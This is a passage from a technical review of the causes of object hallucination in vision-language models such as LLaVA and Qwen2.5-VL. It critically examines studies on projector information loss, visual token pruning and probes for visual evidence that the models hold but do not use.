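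On COCO photographs, the average error was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers had normalized the features by their mean and standard deviation, so always predicting the mean would give an error of about 1. The network therefore recovered roughly 91% of the variation in LLaVA's patch tokens, 20% in Idefics2's and none in Qwen2.5-VL's.

The result for Qwen2.5-VL probably reflects a failure of the reconstruction network. Its average error was 1.069 on all five image collections, which suggests that it learned almost nothing about individual images. Yet Qwen2.5-VL answers detailed questions using these same visual tokens, so they must contain information about the image. The type of network also affects the error. The researchers used a simple network that handles each token separately for LLaVA, and large transformers for the other two models. When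 they tried a transformer on LLaVA, the error on one collection rose from 0.050 to 0.237.

For LLaVA, the reconstruction is good evidence that the projector keeps most of what the encoder provides. The remaining 9% could still matter, because squared error gives the most weight to features that vary a lot between patches, and the difference between a vase and a lamp may add very little to that error.

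Li, Tang and colleagues also tested whether reconstruction error predicts the models' mistakes. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches ones written by people. LLaVA scored 74.0 on the quarter of COCO photographs with the highest error and 87.0 on the quarter with the lowest. For Idefics2, the scores were 40.8 and 66.1. But across all images, the rank correlation between error and caption score was −0.08 for LLaVA and −0.21 for Idefics2, both weak, and Qwen2.5-VL showed none.

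The most relevant result comes from VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people, with the region containing the answer to each question outlined. LLaVA was less accurate when the error in that region was high, and more accurate when the error elsewhere was high. When asked for the fifth number in one photograph, it answered "18" instead of 8. Patches showing the 8 were among the ten with the highest error.

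The correlation is consistent with the projector losing information the model needs, but small or blurred print could plausibly produce it too. Such print is unusual, which could make its patches hard to reconstruct, and it is hard for any model to read. The abstract's claim that high-loss areas "reliably predict" failures is therefore too strong. None of these tests counted invented objects, so the link to object hallucination is indirect.

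### A detector attached to the encoder

In *From Pixels to Tokens*, Shang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) asked whether hallucinations come from an encoder that extracts too little from the image or a projector that aligns the encoder's features poorly with language. They attached a pre-trained object-detection head to the vision encoder of MiniGPT-v2, another open model, and compared the detections with the model's answers to 3,000 POPE questions.

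| | Model's answer right | Model's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection right | 2,396 | 308 |
| Detection wrong | 105 | 191 |

Shang and colleagues counted every disagreement between the detection and MiniGPT-v2's answer as a hallucination, which gave 413 cases. The detection was right in 74.6% of them, so they concluded that the main problem lies in the projector. But their count includes 105 cases where the answer was correct and the detection was wrong, and it leaves out 191 cases where both were wrong. The detection was right for 308 of MiniGPT-v2's 499 wrong answers, or 61.7%.

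That is still a majority, but the two sets of errors overlap a good deal. The model was wrong on 64.5% of the questions the detector got wrong and on 11.4% of those the detector got right. Features that are hard for one system to read may often be hard for the other. Mistakes in COCO's labels could also produce some of the overlap, because they make both a correct detection and a correct answer count as wrong.

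The design cannot separate the projector's errors from the language model's. If the detector finds a lamp and MiniGPT-v2 answers "No", the encoder's output contained evidence of the lamp, but the projector may have lost it or the language model may have failed to use it. Even this conclusion about the encoder holds only if the detector reads exactly the features that MiniGPT-v2 receives. Researchers often train a detection head and its encoder together, which could let the detector find objects that are hard to detect from the original features.

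In a second test, Shang and colleagues added the detected objects and their locations to the prompt as text. Accuracy rose from 83.3% to 88.8%, which they took as support for their explanation. However, a mostly correct list would help whichever component was at fault. If half of the objects asked about are present, the accuracy and F1 scores imply that the number of overlooked objects fell from about 350 to 170, while the number of invented objects stayed at roughly 150 to 170.

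Shang and colleagues then trained 20 additional input vectors to help a model use the list, leaving all its other weights unchanged. Accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.2% for LLaVA-1.5, from 57.7% to 88.1% for MiniGPT-4 and from 83.3% to 90.0% for MiniGPT-v2. The detector alone was right on 90.1% of the questions. The three models probably scored so similarly because they learned to repeat the detector's findings, so we can learn little about their projectors from their improvement.

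### Misalignment without loss

A projector can preserve the evidence but pass it on in a form the language model doesn't connect with the right words. To check for this misalignment, Jing and colleagues compared LLaVA's projected image features with the embeddings of matching captions. The average cosine similarity was between 0.03 and 0.06 on three sets of captions. LLaVA had answered much better with text than with images, so they reasoned that image features closer to the caption embeddings would give a similar benefit. They suggested that the low similarity could be one cause of hallucination.

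Visual tokens don't have to match a caption's embeddings for the language model to answer well, though a match would be enough. The language model multiplies each token by learned weights, which LLaVA's second training stage adjusts to suit the visual tokens; it doesn't compute the token's cosine similarity to a caption. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, visual tokens can lie in directions that word embeddings hardly use, and the language model can learn to extract information from them.

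The measurement also has no useful baseline. Captions of other images might also have a similarity of 0.03, or they might have a similarity of zero, in which case 0.03 would reflect a real match. LLaVA answers most POPE questions correctly with this projector, so low similarity is compatible with good answers. To connect low similarity with hallucination, a study would have to show that the similarity is lower for photographs on which the model invents objects.

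Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that images and text contain different information, so their representations will not become equivalent just because models grow. For example, two street scenes may look almost the same but have quite different captions. In about 2% of image pairs in COCO, the similarity between the images differs from the similarity between their captions by more than 0.4.

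Part of their argument is mathematical. Suppose $v_i$ are the image vectors of several concepts and $w_i$ the corresponding word vectors. A linear map that turns every $v_i$ into $w_i$ exists if and only if

$$\sum_i a_i v_i=0 \quad\text{implies}\quad \sum_i a_i w_i=0$$

for every choice of the numbers $a_i$. If the image vector for a zebra equals the vector for a horse plus the vector for stripes, the same must be true of the words.

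One study collected images for 15,455 analogies, such as king is to queen as man is to woman, to test whether such relations carry over from text models to vision models. Every text model had the right concept among its top ten guesses in more than 75% of cases, while every vision model did so in fewer than 45%. This is evidence against an exact linear match between the text and vision spaces. But LLaVA-1.5's projector is not linear, and the language model transforms its output further, so good answers may not require such a match.

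Their training experiment bears more directly on hallucination. They trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B without any examples of certain concepts, such as zebras, pizzas and umbrellas. They replaced CLIP with an encoder trained to classify images, including images of these concepts, but not trained on captions. The language model could still answer text-only questions about the concepts.

The resulting models named the missing concept in 21.5% of test photographs, compared with 87.3% after training on the full data. They described a pizza as a round pie with a crust, a woman with an umbrella as holding a kite, and a zebra as a black and white striped giraffe. The kite and the giraffe are object hallucinations. At least in the zebra's case, the stripes had reached the language model, but training had not connected them with the word "zebra".

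This kind of error may be easy to correct with more examples. In an early run, the filter missed about 20 pairs that mentioned a "tooth brush", and the model recognized toothbrushes much more often. Ordinary LLaVA-1.5 also uses CLIP, which has learned from captions, and its training data contains many examples of COCO's objects. This kind of misalignment is therefore more likely to explain errors about rare objects than errors about the chairs and dogs in POPE.

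Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 LLaVA models with different encoders of the same architecture. Models whose encoders were better aligned with the language model scored higher on four tests of known weaknesses, including MMVP, but alignment was almost unrelated to scores on two reasoning tests. Many of the encoders came from narrow tasks such as detecting watermarks or faked photographs. Training for those tasks may have weakened general vision as well as alignment, so the correlation does not show whether weaker vision or poorer alignment caused the errors. Gideoni and colleagues describe most of their evidence as circumstantial and have not shown that repairing the alignment reduces the failures.

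### An object that covers one patch

LLaVA's projector keeps one token per patch, but many others reduce the number of tokens, which makes the language model faster. *To Preserve or To Compress* (2024) compared both designs and found that compressing projectors were clearly worse at fine-grained perception but about as good at coarse perception. Averaging affects objects differently depending on their size, which helps explain this result.

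Suppose a projector replaces each two-by-two block of patch tokens with their average. An object covers $m$ of the four patches. Its patches have the vector $o$, and the background patches have the vector $b$. The average is

$$\frac{m\,o+(4-m)\,b}{4}=b+\frac{m}{4}(o-b)$$

When four patch tokens are averaged into one, an object that covers $m$ of the four patches keeps $m/4$ of its difference from the background. An object on one patch therefore keeps only a quarter. Averaging also halves the standard deviation of random variation if that variation is independent from patch to patch. Relative to that variation, the difference changes by a factor of $m/2$. An object on one patch becomes half as distinct as it was in its own patch token, while an object that fills the block becomes twice as distinct as in any single token.

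Averaging also removes the object's position within the block. A clear object on one patch gives the same average as a faint feature, a quarter as strong, on all four. The language model cannot recover the four tokens from their average, although it could have computed the average itself if given all four. The loss may be smaller in practice than this example suggests, because the encoder has already copied some information about an object to tokens elsewhere, as the replacement experiment by Neo and colleagues indicated.

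Qwen2.5-VL uses a more flexible method. It joins the four vectors of each block end to end, and a two-layer network converts the resulting 5,120 numbers into one token of 3,584. The network can learn to preserve a single unusual patch, and the encoder, which was trained together with the projector, can learn to produce features that survive the compression. Reducing the tokens to a quarter may therefore lose less than three quarters of the information.

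A query-based resampler, such as Idefics2's, uses a fixed number of learned query vectors. Each query assigns a weight to every patch token and produces a weighted average of their transformed values:

$$v_j=\sum_{i=1}^{576}a_{ji}\,W e_i$$

When a resampler has only 64 queries, a lamp that covers one patch will be hard to detect unless some query gives that patch a high weight. Idefics2's resampler does not receive the question, so it cannot give the patch more weight when the user asks about a lamp. InstructBLIP's queries can adapt to what the user asks because its resampler also takes the question as input.

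*Matryoshka Query Transformer for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) illustrates how the number of visual tokens affects what a model attends to. In heat maps for a photograph of a desk, the model focused on the monitor with 8 tokens and on the monitor and mouse with 16. With 256, it covered several objects, including a keyboard and a mobile phone. A few selected examples cannot establish a general rule, but these fit the expectation that a model with few tokens attends mainly to the most prominent objects.

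### Hallucinations with fewer visual tokens

A model trained to work with averaged tokens scores almost as well on POPE with them as with the full set. *Matryoshka Multimodal Models* (2024) trained a version of LLaVA-1.5, including its encoder, to accept between 1 and 576 visual tokens. Its POPE score was 87.4 with 576 tokens and 87.0 with 144, the number left after averaging each two-by-two block.

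Averaging visual tokens lowers accuracy more without this training. *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026) reports that averaging lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on POPE from 84.4% to 82.2%. Some of that drop may occur because the averaged tokens differ from those the model saw in training, not because visual evidence is missing.

Other tests are more sensitive to compression than POPE. In *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (2025), randomly removing two thirds of the tokens lowered the POPE score of InternVL3-8B, another open model, from 90.3 to 88.6. Its score on HallusionBench, which tests for errors on charts, illusions and altered images, fell from 49.8 to 37.3. *VPRune* (2026) found that several methods of removing tokens scored close to the full model on adversarial POPE but much worse on reading text and charts.

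POPE accuracy also hides opposite changes in the two kinds of error. *MINT* (2025) reports LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy and F1 score at four token budgets. If half of the objects are present, the adversarial scores imply the following errors in 3,000 questions:

| Visual tokens | Accuracy | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 79.4% | about 265 | about 350 |
| 432 | 80.2% | about 230 | about 365 |
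| 288 | 77.8% | about 205 | about 465 |
| 72 | 70.1% | about 95 | about 805 |

As the number of tokens fell, misses more than doubled and false alarms fell by almost two thirds. The scores for Qwen-VL imply the same pattern. With less visual evidence, these models answered "No" more often. So when losing visual tokens causes an error on a yes-or-no question, the error is usually a missed object. If lost tokens also lead to invented objects, something else must contribute, such as a misleading region among the tokens that remain.

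Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning*, provide the most direct evidence that removing an object's tokens causes the model to miss it. They used nine selection methods to reduce LLaVA-1.5-7B's input from 576 to 64 visual tokens, then used COCO's object outlines to measure how much of each object the selected tokens covered. FastV, which keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the end of the prompt, removed every token of the object in 31% of the questions about objects present in the image. CDPruner, which selects varied tokens relevant to the question, did so in 1.3%.

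The researchers then restored up to eight of the object's tokens, removing one other token for each to keep the total at 64. As a control, they replaced the same other tokens with ones from outside the object. The table gives accuracy for two methods on questions where the object had lost all its tokens.

| Selection method | Questions | Object removed | Object tokens returned | Other tokens added | All 576 tokens |
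|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-token attention | 504 | 12.5% | 61.7% | 13.3% | 57.1% |
| FastV | 1,260 | 5.0% | 64.6% | 5.2% | 68.1% |

Only putting back the object's own tokens restored the correct answers. But even with all 576 tokens, LLaVA-1.5 missed 43% of the objects in the first row and 32% of those in the second, so pruning cannot explain those misses. In the first row, the model did slightly better with 64 tokens than with all of them. The researchers had used the objects' outlines to choose which tokens to put back, which left the language model less to search.

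How tokens are removed can affect the result as much as how many are removed. Tan and colleagues used FastV to choose which 128 tokens to keep in LLaVA-1.5. The model scored 77.8% on POPE when they deleted the other tokens and 50.1% when they set those tokens to zero. The zeroed tokens still drew attention away from the rest of the input, so a test that zeroes tokens instead of deleting them would greatly overstate the loss of evidence.

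Free descriptions gave less uniform results. With 64 tokens and FastV, LLaVA-1.5 mentioned 51% of the objects present, down from 77%, and the hallucinated share of its mentions fell only from 24.7% to 23.7%. With CDPruner, it still mentioned 76% of the objects present, but the hallucinated share rose to 28.5%. Over 500 photographs, that is about 655 invented mentions, compared with 545 for the full model. Compression can therefore increase hallucinations in descriptions even when the model still mentions almost as many real objects. The remaining tokens may contain enough detail to identify the type of scene but too little to rule out plausible objects that are absent.

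CDPruner had the opposite effect on POPE, raising accuracy from 87.0% to 88.0%. *Stop Looking for Important Tokens in Multimodal Language Models* (2025) also reports a better POPE score after removing tokens, as does *MI-Pruner* (2026) for Qwen3-VL. By the data-processing inequality, the remaining tokens cannot contain more evidence than the full set. Either the model with all its tokens failed to use evidence it had, or removing tokens changed its tendency to answer "Yes" in a way that raised its score on these questions.

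## Probing for visual evidence the model holds but does not use

Some models answer better after losing visual tokens, which indirectly suggests that they hold evidence they don't use. Probing tests for this directly by comparing what a separate readout can extract with the answer the model gave. The probes around the projector tested that one component, while other studies have followed the evidence from the encoder through the layers of the language model.

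Most of these studies report a good deal of unused evidence, but few test questions about absent objects, which matter most for object hallucination.

### Encoder readouts and the full model's answers

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tested four vision encoders on their own and inside complete models. The encoders were CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Each model connected one of them to Vicuna, the language model in LLaVA-1.5. The encoders stayed frozen while the complete models were trained, so each model contained exactly the same encoder as the one tested alone.

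Three of the six tasks involve matching points. The first image has one marked point, the second has four, and the model must choose which of the four corresponds to the first. In semantic correspondence, the points mark the same part of two similar objects, such as the left ears of two cats. In object affordance, they mark parts with the same function, such as handles. In low-level matching, they mark the same spot in two photographs of one scene. The other three tasks ask which of two objects is closer to the camera, which of two paintings has the same style as a third, and which image in a set shows a different object from the rest.

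For the matching tasks, Fu and colleagues chose the point whose patch features had the highest cosine similarity to those at the reference point. For depth, they trained a small network to predict distances from the encoder's features. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Guessing | CLIP alone | Model with CLIP | Same model, blank image | DINOv2 alone | Model with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
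| Semantic correspondence | 25 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 53.6 | 22.5 |
| Object affordance | 25 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 | 41.1 | 15.5 |
| Low-level matching | 25 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 | 81.9 | 17.0 |
| Depth | 50 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 88.7 | 65.3 |
| Art style | 50 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 | 67.5 | 53.0 |
| Different object | 32.5 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 | 59.8 | 31.5 |

The complete models did worse than their encoders on every task, and on most tasks the model with CLIP did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. Fu and colleagues concluded that the models fail to use information that is easy to extract from their encoders.

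The averages don't show whether the encoder had the answer on the same questions that the model got wrong, but they do set a minimum. If the readout is right on a share $v$ of the questions and the model on a smaller share $m$, the readout must be right on at least

$$\frac{v-m}{1-m}$$

of the model's errors. For CLIP this gives 61% on depth and 43% on low-level matching, but only 15% on object affordance and 12% on semantic correspondence. The true shares may be higher, although some of the readout's correct answers are lucky guesses. On object affordance, CLIP's readout was itself only slightly better than guessing, and SigLIP's was no better at all (24.8%). The case for unused evidence is therefore much stronger for some of these tasks than for others.

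For the matching tasks, the researchers also located the five marked points and gave the readout the patches to compare, whereas the model had to find the small labels in the image and work out from a long question what to compare before making the comparison. The encoder's features clearly support the comparison once someone has chosen the patches.

Fu and colleagues then applied the same readouts after the projector and at each layer of the language model. Accuracy mostly held until the last layer, where it fell sharply for DINOv2 on object affordance and art style, so the projector had not removed the information. But the readouts were taken only at the visual token positions, and information can stay there through every layer without reaching the position where the model produces its answer.

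The researchers tried to close the gap with better prompts by training up to ten additional input vectors on 1,000 examples of each task, but accuracy improved only slightly. They also fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, with 5,000 examples per task and 16.7 million trainable parameters each time. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model raised accuracy the most.

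Tuning the language model also did the most to correct the models' preference for particular answer letters. Fu and colleagues measured this preference with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between how often the model chose each option and how often that option was correct. On low-level matching, the distance was 0.494 before fine-tuning. It fell to 0.121 when they tuned the language model and 0.364 when they tuned the projector, but was 0.500 when they tuned the encoder. A model that guesses evenly could also have a distance near zero, so the drop is evidence of less letter bias but doesn't establish that the model had learned to match points.

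The set-up favours the language model as the best place for a repair. According to the paper, only the projector in these models had been trained on images and text, while the language model, Vicuna, stayed frozen. LLaVA-1.5's second training stage also adapts the language model to visual tokens, and a language model without that training has more to gain from fine-tuning. The missing training can't explain the whole gap, because Fu and colleagues found a similar one in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder together with the rest of the model.

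Depth and correspondence also differ from object existence. To say whether a room contains a lamp, a model has to connect some patches with a familiar word, but no word describes the match between two points on two cats. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues argue that training teaches these models to move visual information into text, so they can reason only about things that correspond to concepts in language. On this account, a model could fail at correspondence and still recognize lamps well, which is consistent with LLaVA-1.5's accuracy of about 87% on POPE. The same limit applies to *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), which located the bottleneck where vision meets language but probed its four models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, on the slant of textured surfaces rather than on object existence.

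### Reading colour, material and shape from visual tokens

Veikherman and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.6-7B, which uses CLIP, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about properties that do have everyday names. They used 6,074 photographs from a collection with annotated attributes. A typical question asks for the colour of a car and lists 11 options. Questions about material list 15 options, and those about shape list 5.

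To estimate $\mu$, the share of errors that are utilization failures, they used the share of errors in which a probe $M$ detects the evidence:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{\text{number of errors with } M=1}{\text{number of errors}}$$

Their probe, VELens (Visual Evidence Lens), reads the visual tokens inside the language model. At the end of the network, an output head turns the final vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. VELens applies the same head to the vectors at every layer, a technique known as the logit lens, and ranks the words by their scores. For a yellow car, it takes each visual token $k$ inside the box around the car and checks how many competing colours rank below "yellow" at layer $l$:

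$$s_l(k)=\frac{1}{|T^-|}\sum_{u\in T^-}\mathbf{1}\big\{\mathrm{rank}_l(k,u)>r_l(k)\big\}$$

Here $T^-$ is the set of words for the other colours, and $r_l(k)$ is the best rank of any spelling of "yellow". A score of 1 means that "yellow" ranked above all the other colours. Averaging over the box gives one number per layer, and a logistic regression uses these numbers to decide whether the object has the attribute. The researchers trained it on the annotations, using attributes the object has as positive examples and attributes it lacks as negative ones.

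Comparing the word with competing words helps. Internal Confidence, an earlier method by Jiang and colleagues, uses only the highest probability that any visual token gives to the word at any layer. On colour in LLaVA, its area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.79, compared with 0.97 for VELens. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

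A second probe tests whether the model has located the object. Its most accurate version measures the attention from the object's name in the question to the image region that contains the object. Combining both probes gave an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL.

An error counts as a utilization failure only if both probes detect evidence. This was true of 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

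If these figures are right, the encoder and the projector cause few of the hallucinations on this kind of question. Any evidence about the particular image that VELens finds in the visual tokens must have passed through both components. But when VELens detects nothing, its result doesn't show which component lost the evidence.

But the language model's layers can add their own associations. "Yellow" may rank highly for a banana's visual tokens because bananas are usually yellow, even if the encoder recorded only the banana's shape. VELens would then detect colour evidence that did not come from the image.

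The answer key is another problem, because Veikherman and colleagues merged many of the original labels to shorten the lists of options. Beige became white, for example, and octagonal became triangular. A model that calls an octagonal sign "round" or "square" is therefore marked wrong. A probe trained on the merged labels could learn to associate such signs with "triangular", and the model's answer would then look like a failure to use evidence when it was a disagreement about words. LLaVA got 39.2% of the questions wrong, so a fair number of its errors could be of this kind.

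VELens also tests each colour separately, so it might accept both the right colour and the wrong one that the model chose. Calling such an error a utilization failure would be misleading, because the model had evidence for both colours. It would help to know how often this happens.

### Bounds from making the evidence less visible

A probe can be wrong in both directions, so Veikherman and colleagues derived bounds on $\mu$. The lower bound depends on how often the probe correctly finds nothing. Let $b$ be the probability that it finds nothing when the evidence really is missing from an error, which is the case in a share $1-\mu$ of the errors. The probe may also miss some evidence that is present, so

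$$P(M=0\mid\text{error})\ \ge\ b\,(1-\mu),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \mu\ \ge\ 1-\frac{P(M=0\mid\text{error})}{b}.$$

Nobody knows $b$, since that would require knowing which errors lack the evidence. The researchers estimated it by adding noise to the pixels inside the object's box and running the probe again. They assumed that $b$ is at least as high as the rate at which the probe then finds nothing. They reasoned that noise only weakens the evidence, so the probe should find nothing even more often when the evidence is missing.

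For LLaVA, the probe finds nothing in 15.6% of the errors on the original images, and the published lower bound is 77.5%. Putting these into the formula gives

$$1-\frac{0.156}{b}=0.775,\qquad b=\frac{0.156}{0.225}\approx 0.69.$$

So with noise added, the probe finds no evidence in about 69% of the errors. For Qwen2.5-VL, the lower bound of 61.0% implies that the figure is about 77%.

The assumption thus means that, among errors where the evidence is absent, the probe wrongly detects it in no more than 31% for LLaVA and 23% for Qwen2.5-VL. The same formula gives the lower bound for other false positive rates.

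| False positives among errors without evidence | Lower bound, LLaVA | Lower bound, Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 67% |
| 30% | 78% | 57% |
| 50% | 69% | 40% |
| 70% | 48% | 0% |

The claim that most errors are utilization failures is fairly robust for LLaVA, since it would lose its support only if the probe's false-positive rate exceeded 69%. For Qwen2.5-VL, the claim would lose its support at a rate above 40%.

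It is hard to say whether the assumption holds. In its favour, the noise leaves most objects recognizable, so some detections after noise may be correct. The chosen level, which the paper calls 30%, multiplies each pixel value (from 0 to 1) by 0.84 and adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.55. At 90% noise, which destroys most of the object, the probe still reported evidence in 10.4% of LLaVA's errors.

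But noise also destroys misleading cues. In a real representation failure the photograph is intact, so the probe can output "yellow" just because the model recognizes a banana. Noise over the banana may hide what the object is as well as its colour, in which case the probe would have fewer false positives than on real failures. A better test would turn the objects grey and change nothing else, so that any detection of the original colour would be a false positive.

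The upper bound comes from the opposite change, blurring everything outside the box. This raised the detection rate on LLaVA's errors to 88.8%, which puts the upper bound at about 95%. Veikherman and colleagues acknowledge that a bound this high rules out very little.

The attention intervention described earlier multiplied the weight of each visual token in the object's region by about 7.4 before normalization. It corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had detected evidence and 12% of the others, but it also turned 4.7% of previously correct answers wrong. The 12% serves as a baseline, since almost any disturbance will correct some wrong answers. The difference of about 13 points is better evidence that the probe had found information the model could use.

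This correction requires someone to mark the object first. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) instead used attention in the model's deep layers to select the region, then masked the rest. This improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models.

### Blurred images and unchanged answers

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* infers unused visual evidence from answers that stay the same when the image changes. For each question, it blurred the region the question is about and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed, using the KL divergence. Ren and colleagues used the same measure when they removed the image entirely. A sample counted as insensitive if the divergence was below 0.05.

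The central comparison uses 83 samples to which Qwen3-VL was insensitive. Linear probes on the encoders of six models distinguished the blurred images from the originals with 72% to 79% accuracy. The models' most probable word changed in 2% to 11% of the samples (2 to 9 of the 83). The published gap of 66 to 71 points is the probe accuracy minus the percentage of samples in which the word changed.

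The two rates in this subtraction have different baselines. A probe that has learned nothing is right half of the time, because it chooses between two options, while a model that ignores the image changes its answer 0% of the time. So even if the encoder kept no information about the blur, the gap would still be about 50 points.

We can put both figures on a scale that starts at zero by doubling the probe's accuracy and subtracting one. The probes then score between 0.44 and 0.58, and the gap shrinks to between 38 and 47 points. The gap is still large, but an unchanged answer may simply be correct.

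This is especially likely for absent objects. If there is no lamp in the photograph, "No" is the right answer before and after the blur. On POPE, Qwen3-VL was wrong on only 10.5% of the fifth of samples where it was least sensitive and on none of the fifth where it was most sensitive, so insensitivity does give some warning of errors. On MMVP the relationship was reversed, with error rates of 15% for the least sensitive fifth and 25% for the most sensitive.

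The 83 samples were also chosen because a model barely responded to them, so a low rate of changed answers is unsurprising. The paper compares them with samples that drew a strong response, which show that the language models can react to a blurred region. But probe accuracy was also higher on those samples, at 0.86 to 0.91, which suggests that the blur was easier to detect in them. Some of the insensitivity on the 83 samples may therefore reflect a smaller change in the encoder's output.

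### Probes for objects that are absent

None of these experiments shows what happens inside a model when it hallucinates an object. Veikherman and colleagues explain how VELens could be extended to questions about whether an object is present, but their experiments don't include such questions. The extended version would read the visual tokens of the whole image and train on labels listing the objects in each image.

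Absence is harder to detect than colour because it depends on every token. Suppose a readout reports a lamp whenever at least one of the 576 visual tokens scores above a threshold, and each token in a room without lamps has a 0.1% chance of doing so by accident. If these accidents are independent, the readout will report a lamp in

$$1-0.999^{576}\approx 44\%$$

of such rooms. Real tokens are not independent, so the actual figure would differ, but a readout with very few errors per token can still have many false alarms per image. The language model faces the same problem when it searches the image for a lamp.

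In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict hallucinations before the model had generated a word. They asked eight models 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, including POPE, and had another language model judge which answers contained a hallucination. The probes learned to predict these judgments from three kinds of vector: the average output of the vision encoder, the state of the last visual token in the language model, and the state of the last token of the question.

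In the language model's final layer, probes on the last question token had an average AUC of 0.87. The averages for the last visual token and the encoder's output were both 0.69. Kogilathota and colleagues emphasize that visual features alone work well in a few models, such as Qwen2.5-VL, where they reach 0.79, but the last question token still does better there, at 0.92.

These probes predict whether the model will make an error, not whether an object is present. The encoder's output doesn't depend on the question, so a probe that reads only this output can't identify which object the question names. It can learn which kinds of image the model tends to get wrong. The benchmarks include charts and mathematical diagrams as well as photographs. Suppose a model were wrong on 60% of the diagrams and 10% of the photographs. With equal numbers of each, a probe that could only tell diagrams from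 photographs would have an AUC of 0.77.

The question token raises a similar difficulty, since its state reflects the question's wording and often the answer the model is about to give. A probe could learn that "Yes" is often wrong for certain kinds of question. Two baselines would help detect this, one trained on the question's text alone and one given only the name of the benchmark it comes from.

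If a model answers "Yes" to every POPE question, it is wrong exactly when the object is absent, so predicting its errors amounts to detecting absence. More generally, a probe that could separate incorrect "Yes" answers from correct ones on POPE alone would be good evidence that the model had encoded the object's absence, but an average over six benchmarks can't show this.

Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to visual tokens and found that the tokens over an object often decode to its name, increasingly so in later layers. This could also provide a test for invented objects, since a caption that mentions a lamp is suspect if no visual token supports "lamp" at any layer.

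A small, informal experiment applied this idea to false alarms in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its author asked the model whether there was a lamp in 39 photographs without one, and it answered "Yes" every time. But the visual tokens supported the lamp much less than the objects in the picture, as measured with a variant of the logit lens. Among the 32,000 words in the vocabulary, the median rank was 16 for objects that were present, 111 for the lamp, and 430 for absent objects that the question hadn't named.

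When the author instead asked which of two objects was in the image, such as a lamp or a dog, the model answered correctly in 75 of 78 attempts. It could use visual evidence to choose between two objects even though that evidence had no effect on its yes-or-no answers. This is the clearest example here of a false alarm that occurred while the model still held the relevant evidence, and it suggests that a general tendency to answer "Yes" was the immediate cause.

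It may not be typical, however. The model also answered "Yes" all 39 times when the object was present, whereas on POPE the same model misses objects far more often than it invents them. The question came before the image, the reverse of the usual order, which may have contributed to the bias. This order also let the question influence the visual tokens, which probably explains why naming the lamp raised its rank from 430 to 111. Choosing between a lamp and a dog is easier than judging whether a lamp is present, for the same reason that choosing between two captions was easier for CLIP. Many of the photographs showed one prominent object, such as a dog or a car. In a cluttered living room with a lamp-like vase, the gap between present and absent objects could be much smaller.

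### What a successful probe leaves open

Suppose a probe detects that the living room has no lamp, but the model still answers "Yes". The language model may be unable to extract a signal that the probe finds easily, because the probe was trained only on labelled examples of that one question, while the model has to answer thousands of kinds of question with the same weights.

In a simple example of how large this difference can be, each image produces two numbers. The first varies with a standard deviation of 10 for reasons unrelated to lamps. The second is on average 0.1 higher when there is a lamp, and otherwise varies with a standard deviation of only 0.02. A probe that reads only the second number will be right about 99% of the time. If the model's next layer adds the two numbers together, the variation in the first hides the 0.1 difference, and even the best threshold on the sum is right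 only about 50% of the time. The layer would need different weights to use the information that the probe detects.

Whether to call that a representation failure or a utilization failure is partly a matter of choice, because either training the language model or using an encoder that produces a stronger signal could correct it. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language* (2026) finds that the overlap between a model's internal vectors correlates strongly with specific errors. If the vectors for lamps and vases overlap heavily, a trained probe may still separate them while the model keeps confusing the two objects. The same vectors can therefore be evidence of both unused information and poor representations.

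A probe's high average accuracy is also little evidence about the model's errors. If the model answers 90% of the questions correctly, a probe could reach 90% by being right on exactly the same questions, and it would have found no unused evidence. To find such evidence, the probe has to be right on questions the model gets wrong. For hallucination, false alarms need to be checked separately from misses, since a probe that predicts "present" too readily will score well on the misses.

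To test whether a probe's success could be due to chance, *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares each probe with 1,000 copies trained on randomly shuffled answers. If the shuffled copies often do as well, the original probably hasn't learned a real relationship between the features and the answers. According to the paper, a weak result doesn't prove the information is absent, because its probes use features averaged over the whole image, which can hide small objects.

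Shuffling can't detect spurious cues, though, such as a sofa beside most of the lamps. A probe that detects sofas will easily beat its shuffled copies, because shuffling also breaks the connection between sofas and lamps. To rule this out, researchers need pairs of photographs that differ only in whether the lamp is there. They can make these by editing out the lamp, for example. They should also keep all questions about one photograph on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the probe may just recognize the photograph.

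Even with all these controls, the probe would show only that the evidence is present and readable. To find out whether the answer depends on it, researchers have to change the internal vectors and see whether the answer changes, as in activation patching.

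## Intervening inside the language model

Two common ways to change a model's internal states are activation patching and ablation.

### Activation patching and ablation

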